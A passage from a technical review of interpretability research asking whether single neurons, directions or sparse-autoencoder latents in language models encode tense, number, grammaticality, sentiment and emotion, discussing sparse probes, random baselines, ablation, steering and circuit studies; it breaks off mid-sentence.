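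By this reasoning, tense should behave much like part of speech, since a model needs it just as often. But a larger model could also split tense up, perhaps with different neurons for the past tense in stories and in news reports. The best single neuron would then get worse at detecting past tense in general.

The effect of removing one neuron also depends on model size. Removing a French neuron hardly affected other text. Its effect on French text was 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, which has 43 times as many neurons. One would expect this 40-fold drop if larger models spread the processing of French across more neurons, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

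### Features that no small set captures

Some features needed many neurons at every model size. Common prefixes and suffixes were not concentrated in a few neurons, although dense probes detected them quite accurately. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that a suffix is a property of a single token, so the token's vector contains this information before any MLP processes it, and the model does not need a dedicated neuron.

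This result slightly reduces a concern about the BERT studies, that a dimension that seemed to encode tense might only have detected "-ed". If Pythia's neurons rarely specialise in suffixes, a neuron that detects past tense well is less likely to be just an "-ed" detector. Some concern remains because the researchers don't report results for each suffix.

Gurnee and colleagues also hoped to find a neuron that detects false statements, but sparse probes did badly. Accuracy kept rising as the probes used more neurons, until it reached 90% with about 1,024. They think this larger probe detected surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

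The researchers also failed to show that the model uses the individual neurons that predict facts about people. Some neurons predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing any one of them hardly affected the model's answers when it classified people by these properties. Either an earlier layer had already computed the fact and the neuron merely reflected it, or other neurons compensated for the removed neuron.

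### Ten units for grammaticality

A few units seem unlikely to encode whether a sentence is grammatical, because that depends on the whole sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of grammaticality in six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained linear probes to separate the originals from the damaged versions, using the model's vector at the last token, usually a full stop.

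The probes were tested on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A dense probe on one layer gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 80% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. The probability the model assigned, adjusted for length, was higher for the grammatical sentence in 75% to 80%. For subject–verb agreement, the probes were right in 88% to 97% of pairs. They were worse than probability at recognising implausible but grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the battle", so they had not simply learned to detect anything odd.

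Wang and colleagues tested how few units a probe needs by joining the vectors from all layers and increasing an L1 penalty until only a small share of the weights was nonzero. They then trained a new probe on the selected units and compared it with probes on 30 random sets of the same size. At the strictest setting, which kept 0.01% of the weights, the probe used about 4 units in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. It still worked well, and they conclude that a handful of neurons may be enough to localise grammaticality. But the probes on random sets also did surprisingly well, and the selected units had a clear advantage only when the sets were very small.

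Wang and colleagues use "neurons" to mean dimensions of the residual stream, so the objection to the BERT counts applies here too. Their study doesn't report results for a random rotation either. A grammaticality direction spread across thousands of dimensions would have a small component in nearly all of them, which would explain why the random sets did so well.

When all the layers are joined, a dimension of the residual stream often has a similar value in neighbouring layers, and the L1 penalty tends to keep only one of these near-copies. The selected units also came disproportionately from the last layer, while the random ones came evenly from all layers, so some of the selected units' advantage may come from being in a better layer.

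### What random units can reveal

A random baseline helps to separate two questions that a sparse probe's score mixes together: whether a few units are sufficient, and whether those particular units are special. Suppose past tense raises every unit in a layer by half a standard deviation, so that no unit is a specialist. If the two tenses are equally common and the noise is normally distributed and independent between units, a probe that averages k random units has an accuracy of

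Φ(0.5√k / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If each pair of units instead has noise with a correlation of 0.5, extra units help much less, because they repeat one another's errors.

| Random units | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 79% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% |

In the opposite case, only one neuron encodes the feature. A probe using that neuron alone is highly accurate, while a probe using eight random neurons from a layer of 2,048 would include it only 0.4% of the time and would otherwise do no better than guessing.

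If random neurons predict a feature well, the feature isn't confined to a few places. If their accuracy keeps rising as more are added, they carry partly independent evidence, but if it soon levels off, that suggests they are redundant. The gap between chosen and random neurons shows how concentrated the feature is. In Gurnee and colleagues' averages, random neurons improve from 0.57 to 0.76 as k goes from one to eight, so information about a typical feature is widespread. But one chosen neuron is still better than eight random ones, so the information isn't spread evenly.

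Two recent studies of hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts, develop these comparisons further. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) draws its random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, so the selected neurons cannot do better merely because they come from better layers. On one trivia dataset, the selected neurons did better than the random average at every number of neurons tested. Elsewhere, they did so only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and 128 in a Llama model. A few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

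*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) checks the selected neurons for duplicates. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons selected by a sparse probe had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with other neurons. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the examples and reran the selection, the probe selected the same neurons only some of the time. Its ranking of neurons also had little in common with a dense probe's. The theory of the L1 penalty predicts these results when several neurons carry nearly the same information. Hallucination is a much vaguer property than tense, so tense neurons may be more stable, but a claim to have found one needs the same checks.

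Probes can easily read information from random neurons that have little effect on the model's output. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing neurons selected for verbs in Llama-3 changed the part-of-speech tag for 46.3% of verbs, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. The figures for nouns were 22.3% and 4.9%.

### Tense and sentiment since 2025

Most recent probing studies of tense do not limit the number of neurons a probe can use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) examines word forms, including verb tense, in 25 transformer models, and *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) examines tense together with aspect, the difference between "walked", "was walking" and "had walked". Both use ordinary classifiers on whole hidden vectors, which can show that a layer contains information about tense but not whether a few neurons hold it.

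Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, limited the number of units in their probes for tense, voice, sentiment and subject matter in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for all four features, so they could check whether a unit that predicted tense also predicted sentiment. Their k-sparse probes read the latents of sparse autoencoders, not neurons, and generally needed about ten latents before accuracy stopped rising. Most latents responded to only one of the four features, while the dimensions of the model's own vectors were less specific. So even in simple artificial sentences, and with units trained to be sparse, a single unit usually did not fully capture a feature as basic as tense.

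*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) repeated the deletion test from the 2017 sentiment unit on Qwen3-4B, but removed a direction instead of a unit. The direction was an axis from pleasant to unpleasant emotions, derived by averaging the model's activations over short stories. A probe on the full vectors separated positive from negative Treebank sentences with an AUC of 0.909. After the researchers removed the axis and retrained the probe, the AUC was 0.907. This drop was small but well beyond what removing random directions caused, so the axis carried sentiment information, but the rest of the vector carried nearly all of it too.

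## What happens when the chosen neurons are changed

To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers change the neuron's value while the model runs and see what happens to the output. They do this in three main ways.

- Ablation, as already described, sets the neuron to zero or to its average. If "yesterday she" no longer leads to "walked", the model needed the neuron for that prediction.
- Activation patching copies a value from one text to another. The model processes "yesterday she", but with the neuron at the value it had on "every day she". If the prediction shifts to "walks", the neuron carries some of the difference between the two texts.
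- Steering sets the neuron to a value of the researcher's choice, or adds to its value. This reveals what the neuron can do to the output, which may be more than it does in normal use.

A neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output weights, so it can predict a feature perfectly and still have little effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on past-tense contexts and 0 on all others, and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the score of "walked" relative to "walks". A probe using only this neuron would identify past-tense contexts without error. But the neuron raises the relative score of "walked" by only 0.02, while the full model may score "walked" several points above "walks". The neuron could still have a larger effect on another prediction, such as whether "ago" comes next.

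### Changing tense, number and gender in translations

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, steered neurons in networks that translate United Nations documents from English. In each network, one LSTM reads the English sentence and another writes the translation. To find a tense neuron, they fitted a simple statistical model to each neuron in the reading LSTM and kept the one that best predicted the tense of the translated verb. They then changed that neuron's value at the English verb, moving it from its average for one tense towards or beyond its average for the other. The change counted as a success if the matching word in the translation had the new tense. These are their best results for Spanish:

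| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Most failures to change tense were partial. Only 7% of past-tense verbs and 8% of present-tense verbs kept their old tense, while 25% and 42%, respectively, matched no tensed word in the new translation. The changes lowered overall translation quality slightly, by about 2 points of BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for similarity to human translations.

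Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are more distributed than tense, since changing more than five neurons did not help. Gender may also be hard to change because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the network has to choose a different noun. In one of their examples, the feminine *partes* became the masculine *partidos*. Many nouns have no suitable synonym of the other gender, so changing even a perfect gender neuron would often fail to change the gender of the translation.

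A related neuron in an English–Arabic network detected tense rather poorly, with an F1 score of 0.56. Its activation was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held", but it was also weakly positive on nouns like "videos". Similar neurons appeared in other translation networks, with absolute correlations of up to 0.69. In networks trained only to copy English sentences, the highest absolute correlation was 0.33. This suggests that a tense neuron forms when the task requires the network to determine tense.

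To change the tense in examples from five languages, Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to −1 for Russian, −3 for Spanish, 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which rarely marks tense. The hidden values of an LSTM always lie between −1 and 1, so most of these settings could not occur in normal use. The examples show that one neuron can force a change of tense, but not that the network normally relies on this neuron to choose the tense.

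### Two units for number over long distances

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, chose their units by ablation instead of prediction. Their network, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, had two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked how often the network still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the same verb with the wrong number. Two units stood out, number 988 for singular subjects and number 776 for plural ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

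| Sentence | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | little change | 48.0 |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences with a misleading noun before the verb. On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so this less specific test alone would have missed it.

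Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the units operate. At the subject, the unit's input gate opens and the unit stores the subject's grammatical number. The input gate then mostly closes, and the forget gate keeps the stored value until the verb. A third unit, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections hold the number units' forget gates open and their input gates shut. The number units' output weights then favour either singular or plural verbs. This is much stronger evidence than a high probe score, because it explains how the value is stored, how it is kept and how it affects the output.

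Even so, the two units do not hold all the information about number. Ten other units store the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for "the boy greets" but gives the wrong answer after "the boy near the cars". Removing these ten together hurt accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. In this network, number is localised to single units only when it has to be stored across an intervening noun. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for the sentiment unit, that LSTM gates favour single units for stored values.

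Neither Bau and colleagues nor Lakretz and colleagues used a sparsity penalty to find their units, so their results can't come from an L1 probe's tendency to pick one neuron out of several similar ones.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

A transformer can attend directly to the subject, so a unit that stores whether the subject is singular or plural is less necessary. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses the verb form, using a 2025 benchmark from Marks and colleagues. Each sentence in the benchmark stops just before a verb and is paired with a version in which one noun is switched between singular and plural.

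| Pattern | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

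For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose a group of neurons, called a circuit, and 40 other pairs to test it. Their measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. They compare m in four conditions: in the normal model (m_full), with every neuron set to its average (m_none), with only the circuit's neurons keeping their real values (m_kept), and with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages (m_removed). Two ratios summarise the results:

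faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)
completeness = (m_removed − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, m might be 4 in the normal model, 0.5 when every neuron's value is replaced, 3.8 when only the circuit's neurons keep their real values, and 0.8 when only the circuit's neurons have their values replaced. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.94, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.09.

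Completeness is needed because faithfulness doesn't detect duplicate neurons. If two neurons each carry the subject's number and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit alone still produces the right verb. The model also gets the verb right when the circuit is removed, because the other neuron remains, so completeness is near 1 instead of 0. Both ratios measure only what the MLP neurons contribute, because attention keeps working in all four conditions and subtracting m_none removes any preference the model has without informative neurons.

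### Choosing neurons by their estimated effect

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at every token. Ablating them one by one, as Lakretz and colleagues did with 1,300 units, would take far too many runs. They estimate each neuron's effect instead:

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence, v(x′) is its activation on the partner, and ∂m/∂v is the gradient, or how much m changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 1.5 on "the parents" and 0.5 on "the parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.2.

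This estimate can be wrong because the gradient may change between the two activations. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points in between. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which requires ten backward passes. They got better results from RelP, a method that Jafari and colleagues also developed at about the same time. When calculating gradients, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, so it needs only one backward pass. It freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and part of the MLP's nonlinear function.

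Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of the residual vector, so multiplying each sum by its gradient counts the product twice. For example, if the sums are 3 and 5, their product is 15, but their scores are 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 3 = 15, which total 30. RelP therefore halves the gradients at this multiplication so that the scores add up to the product.

These approximations affect only which neurons are chosen for the circuit. Arora and colleagues calculate faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a bad approximation would lead to a worse circuit but could not make a bad circuit score well.

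With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. Sparse-autoencoder latents needed about the same number for the same result. With integrated gradients, the neurons did somewhat worse than the latents. The hundredfold advantage of MLP neurons over the coordinates of the MLP's output was also measured with integrated gradients. Results were similar on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The neurons may do better than the output coordinates because a few neurons have very large scores, so a small group accounts for most of the total effect. The output coordinates have more even scores, and the highest ones are concentrated in the last two layers.

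### Why 200 neurons is sparse but far from one

Two hundred out of 459,000 neurons is sparse, about one in 2,300, but none of them has the role that unit 776 has in the LSTM. For sentences like "the secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list the neurons with the highest integrated-gradients scores at each token. At "cars", just before the verb, the highest score is 0.52, the tenth 0.20 and the twentieth 0.10. Some neurons have negative scores, which means they push towards the wrong verb. Removing the top neuron would therefore probably weaken the model's preference for the correct verb without reversing it.

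The count of 200 agreement neurons may be too high because it includes the same neuron again at each token. One neuron in layer 19, for example, is listed for the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The count could also be too low, since Arora and colleagues choose a new circuit for each pattern and use only short English templates. Questions, longer sentences and other languages could involve more neurons. They say that even a circuit of this size has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for ways to group neurons that do similar work.

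Individual neurons in the same family of models can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So a transformer can depend heavily on one neuron for one step of a task, but on this evidence it doesn't handle agreement that way.

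### Emotion and a few neurons per layer

Sentiment has received less attention at the level of neurons than emotion, which divides it into categories such as anger and joy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, told Llama 3.2 3B to respond to everyday events in one of six emotions. For each emotion and layer, they computed a direction in the residual stream by averaging over many events and subtracting what the six versions had in common. They then ranked the MLP neurons by their contribution to this direction:

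contribution of neuron j = aⱼ (wⱼ · v)

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is the vector of its output weights and v is the emotion direction. A neuron ranks highly if it is strongly active and its output weights point towards the emotion.

When Wang and colleagues set the two highest-ranked neurons in every layer to zero, the model's activations moved sharply away from the emotion direction. Zeroing four per layer had a larger effect, but increasing the number to 128 added little. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model has 28 layers, so two to four neurons per layer is 56 to 112 in total.

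Wang and colleagues chose the neurons because they contribute to the emotion direction, then removed them and measured the effect along the same direction, so some drop was inevitable. The experiment shows that a few neurons account for most of the MLPs' contribution to that direction, but it doesn't show that the model stops writing angrily without them.

A separate steering experiment tested the output by adding each emotion's typical activation pattern to a set of neurons and attention heads. The model then expressed the intended emotion in 99.65% of its responses, as judged by another language model with manual checks. Asking for the emotion in the prompt gave 98.96%, and adding the emotion direction to the residual stream gave 91.22%. But the sets were large, with a budget of about 560 neurons and heads per emotion. The neurons were much more specific to each emotion than the heads were,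 since different emotions shared only about 6% of their neurons but 45% of their attention heads.

Failed steering doesn't prove that a representation is missing. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the directions for happiness and surprise worked more than 92% of the time, but adding those for anger, sadness, fear and disgust worked less than 5% of the time, even though the model could express all four when asked. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist steering towards negative emotions.

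### When removing neurons changes nothing

Ablating supposed emotion neurons can have little effect or even improve the model's performance. Wang and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2025) found only inconsistent or trivial changes when they masked such neurons in Llama models. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected the 1% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that appeared most specific to particular emotions and set them to zero while the model classified the emotion of a text. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points for surprise but rose for the other five emotions, with gains ranging from 1.2 points for fear to 7.9 for anger.

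Zheng and colleagues conjecture that other neurons with similar functions took over. Such redundancy can hide a neuron's role. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score of "walked" relative to "walks", and the rest of the model subtracts 1. The total is 5, so the model chooses "walked". Removing one neuron lowers the total to 3, and removing two lowers it to 1, so the model still chooses "walked". The model switches to "walks" only when all three are removed and the total falls to −1. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time and looked only at the chosen word would conclude that none of them mattered.

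Measuring scores instead of choices helps here, since each ablation lowers the total by 2. But it doesn't help if a later part of the model responds the same way to any total above 1. In that case, the only way to tell a redundant neuron from an unused one is to remove neurons in groups.

The emotion results could be due to redundancy, but the selection method may also have picked the wrong neurons. Zheng and colleagues measure the share of tokens, P, on which a neuron fires for each emotion, then calculate the entropy, −Σ P log P, and treat low entropy as a sign of specificity. This works if the six shares add up to 1, but the printed formula doesn't rescale them. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion would then have an entropy of 0.04, using natural logarithms, while one that fires on half the tokens for anger and 1% for each of the other emotions would have 0.58. The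 method would therefore rate the rarely active neuron as more specific, although removing it would do little.

To get a clearer result, Zheng and colleagues developed another method that weakens neurons instead of removing them. It starts with the 10% of neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the emotion. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the method strengthens the intervention. On separate test data, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points for the six emotions. This is weak evidence that the neurons are specific to emotion, since the method is designed to strengthen the intervention until accuracy falls, and weakening a tenth of all neurons could disrupt many tasks. The experiment needs a comparison with random neurons adjusted the same way, much as Lakretz and colleagues compared their ten units with random groups of ten.

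### Removing a direction instead of neurons

Intervening on the residual stream can avoid the problem of redundancy, because the contributions of all neurons add up there. If v is a sentiment direction of length 1, replacing an activation vector h with h − (v·h)v removes everything along that direction, however many neurons contributed to it. Tigges and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that it greatly reduced a model's ability to classify film reviews. However, the result doesn't show which neurons were involved.

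Later work has mostly replaced the single direction with several. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier could separate each pair of emotions in the activations of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and used the results as distances for a map. In 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, the map agreed significantly better than chance with human ratings of how pleasant and exciting the emotions are. Yet the distances between 20 emotions in Gemma were spread over about 17 of a possible 19 dimensions. Choi and Weber attribute much of this spread to noise, but it means a positive–negative axis captures only part of how the emotions differ.

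Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether models use such directions to judge sentiment. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The directions span seven dimensions, and a probe given only a text's positions along them classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. Probes on the full vectors were only about three percentage points more accurate.

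When Khan and colleagues removed all seven emotion dimensions while the models were running, the models' own accuracy on tweets fell from about 87% to 78%. So the models rely on this information to some extent, but can still classify most tweets without it. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the comparison was uneven because removing the emotion dimensions changed the activations much more. In the larger model, removing the emotion dimensions reduced the activations' average squared length by 8.1%, compared with 0.35% for random dimensions.

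Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion dimensions, so that this change was as large as the change to the random ones. Accuracy then fell by 2.4 points more for the emotion dimensions than for the random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Matching the size of the changes makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves most of the emotion information in place, so these small differences do not measure how much the models depend on that information overall. Up to two thirds of the ordinary sentiment direction lay within the seven emotion dimensions, so Khan and colleagues caution that the effects may not be specific to emotion.

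### From the year to the verb

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) did find a single direction that controls the tense of the output. The experiment used prompts that require a model to turn a year into a tense. For example, the model should predict "was" after "In 1960 there", and "will" or "is" after "In 2040 there". The researchers looked for the place where OLMo2-7B stores the resulting tense.

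Their method, distributed alignment search, is a form of activation patching that changes only one direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Suppose the model is processing "In 1960 there", with vector h at the year, and the vector for "In 2040 there" is h′. The patched vector is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

If the position along v is −3 for 1960 and 2 for 2040, the patch adds 5v. Training adjusts v so that such patches change the predicted tense as often as possible. If the patched model then continues "In 1960 there" with "will", v carries the information about the year that determines the tense.

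van Adrichem and colleagues found a direction that works in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. Since training chooses v to make the patches succeed, success alone might show only that the search is powerful. But the search found no such direction in a network with random weights, and random directions in the trained model did not work either. Nor did patches from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there". Disabling attention and MLP layers one at a time also pointed to the same token and the same layers.

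However, the direction is already present at the year, before the model selects a verb, so it is not a detector of past tense. In early layers, patches from four-digit numbers that were not years also produced the expected tense more than 90% of the time. The direction may represent something like the size of a number that looks like a year, which the model later compares with its representation of the present. The model might determine the tense differently for a verb in a story or after "yesterday".

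Finding one direction for a feature doesn't imply that one neuron represents it. Unlike Bau and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search isn't tied to the network's axes, and many MLP neurons can contribute to the direction it finds.

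## Sparse autoencoders and their latents for tense, number and sentiment

Distributed alignment search finds one direction for a feature the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of directions at once, without labels, and researchers then search them for tense, number or sentiment. Ideally, each feature would have a single latent, however many neurons contributed to it. Studies of Llama, Gemma and Pythia models have found latents that track grammar, but there are usually several for each feature.

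### How an autoencoder learns its latents

An autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 16. Its encoder computes the latents' activations f, and its decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each latent has a row in Wₑ, which determines when it is active, and a column in W_d, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only these matrices and the constants bₑ and b_d, to minimise

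‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, since ReLU keeps every fᵢ at zero or above. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Olshausen and Field also had to prevent this kind of rescaling.

Suppose x has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three latents, with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) by setting the first latent to 2, with a penalty of 2λ, or by setting the second to 1.2 and the third to 1.6, with a penalty of 2.8λ. If past-tense verbs often produce vectors along (0.6, 0.8), training therefore favours a latent for that direction, even though past tense is spread over two coordinates in the model itself.

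The L1 penalty also distorts the reconstruction. With the first latent alone, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4 the latent's activation is 1.8 instead of 2, the same shrinkage as in the lasso. Gated autoencoders reduce this problem by determining which latents are active separately from how active they are. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty, keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. A latent whose activation is never among the k largest receives no training signal, so Solinsky and Pakhomov periodically trained such "dead" latents to reconstruct the vector by themselves.

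Most of the linguistic studies apply autoencoders to the residual stream or to attention and MLP outputs, so many MLP neurons can contribute to a single latent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling models with autoencoders, describes the encoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. It adds that the encoder's weights may not cleanly represent the features they detect, so the decoder direction is the better guide to what a latent represents.

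Interest in sparse autoencoders grew out of the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated kinds of input. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A human rater found the latents of their autoencoder much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. The comparison tested how easily a person could describe a unit from examples, which is a weaker standard than reliably detecting or controlling a chosen feature.

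### What the reconstruction leaves out

The accuracy of a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions limits how much its latents can reveal about the model. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, replaced the activations of Llama 3 8B with their autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On this scale, 0% is the model's performance with the activations set to zero and 100% is its original performance. The autoencoder, which they had trained mostly on English text, scored 93% for English, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese.

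Some reconstructions are much worse. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) inserted a published autoencoder into layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's accuracy on a past-tense exercise fell from 81% to 13%. Their own autoencoder, trained on Wikipedia text in seven languages, left accuracy at 81%. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the reconstruction error back whenever they changed a latent, so the rest of the vector did not change.

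Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on a copy of the model with its initial random weights. The two sets of autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in the activations. The random model has learned no grammar, so explained variance can't be used to tell whether an autoencoder has found grammatical features.

### Grammar shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues studied the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. Using Universal Dependencies labels for those languages, they trained a separate probe for each combination of feature and language. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the probe's output. A few latents accounted for most of the effect, while many others had weak effects. The team kept the top 32 latents for each probe.

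Different languages shared up to half of their combined top latents for a feature. The autoencoders had eight latents per dimension, or about 33,000 in Llama, so two random sets of 32 latents would almost never share one. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

They also tested the probes after removing every latent that appeared in the top sets of at least two languages, and the Llama probes' average accuracy dropped to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. This test shows what the probes depend on, but the model could use other information when it chooses a word.

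The latents were also not completely specific. On average, the sets for two different feature values, such as past tense and plural, overlapped by 13.9%. The sets for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, probably because words like the French pronoun "il" mark both.

Languages share fewer latents when their grammars differ greatly. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared matching English and Chinese features in Llama 3.1 8B. The two languages shared more latents for meaning and for conventions such as politeness than for word forms and syntax. Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so there may be less for a shared tense latent to represent.

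### Changing the tense with latents

Brinkmann and colleagues next had Llama 3 8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one latent at a multiple of the highest value they had recorded for it in ordinary text. They chose one latent per feature by hand, looking for a clear activation pattern. For each setting, the model translated 64 sentences, and they used their probes to check whether, for example, a present-tense sentence had become past. Setting one latent was often enough to change the intended feature and rarely changed other grammatical features, but for some features it often failed.

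The experiment shows that a single latent can change grammar, much as Bau and colleagues' tense neuron could. As in that work, the settings went beyond normal values, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. The best setting varied with the feature and the language. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the translation.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues used more latents and a simpler task. Each prompt contained a time word and a gap, as in "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", and the model had to choose between "barks", "barked" and "will bark". To find tense latents, they combined rankings by probe weights and by similarity to words such as "did" and "will", then kept the latents that improved the model's choices on 30 development prompts per tense. This left 6 latents for past, 11 for present and 24 for future, across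 layers 15 and 16.

In the main result, accuracy on 500 test prompts per tense rose by 11 percentage points for present (from 39% to 50%) and future (from 76% to 87%), but by only 3 for past (from 81% to 84%). The results for the other tenses raise doubts about what the latents represent. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the team multiplied one group's activations in layer 15 by five.

| Latents multiplied | Past prompts | Present prompts | Future prompts |
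|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 39 | 77 |
| Past | 84 | 36 | 85 |
| Present | 77 | 42 | 81 |
| Future | 83 | 38 | 87 |

The "past" latents helped more with future prompts than with past ones. All three groups improved the future score, which is less surprising because every latent selected for past or present was also selected for future. The past and future groups may push the model away from the present tense more than towards a particular alternative. The model also has to answer with the letter of an option, so some latents may just help it connect the time word with the right letter.

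Setting the past latents to zero in both layers lowered accuracy on past prompts only from 81% to 78%. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that other latents make up for the zeroed ones. Increasing the English latents also helped with past and present in German, but not with future.

Jing and colleagues found an even weaker effect for past tense. Their study covers 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 sentences for each feature and 50 minimally edited versions without it. For every latent they calculated two probabilities. PS is the chance that a latent turns on when the feature is added to a sentence where the latent was off, and PN is the chance that it turns off when the feature is removed from a sentence where it was on. They ranked latents by the harmonic mean,

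2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

so a latent had to do well on both. GPT-4o then checked the ten best. In the layers they report, the selected latents averaged 0.75 for English word forms, a group that includes past tense, and 0.82 for English syntax.

These scores measure prediction. To test control, the team set latents to 10 or to 0 while the model generated text, and GPT-4o judged whether the feature had become more or less prominent. Results for three latents per feature, changed one at a time, are in percent:

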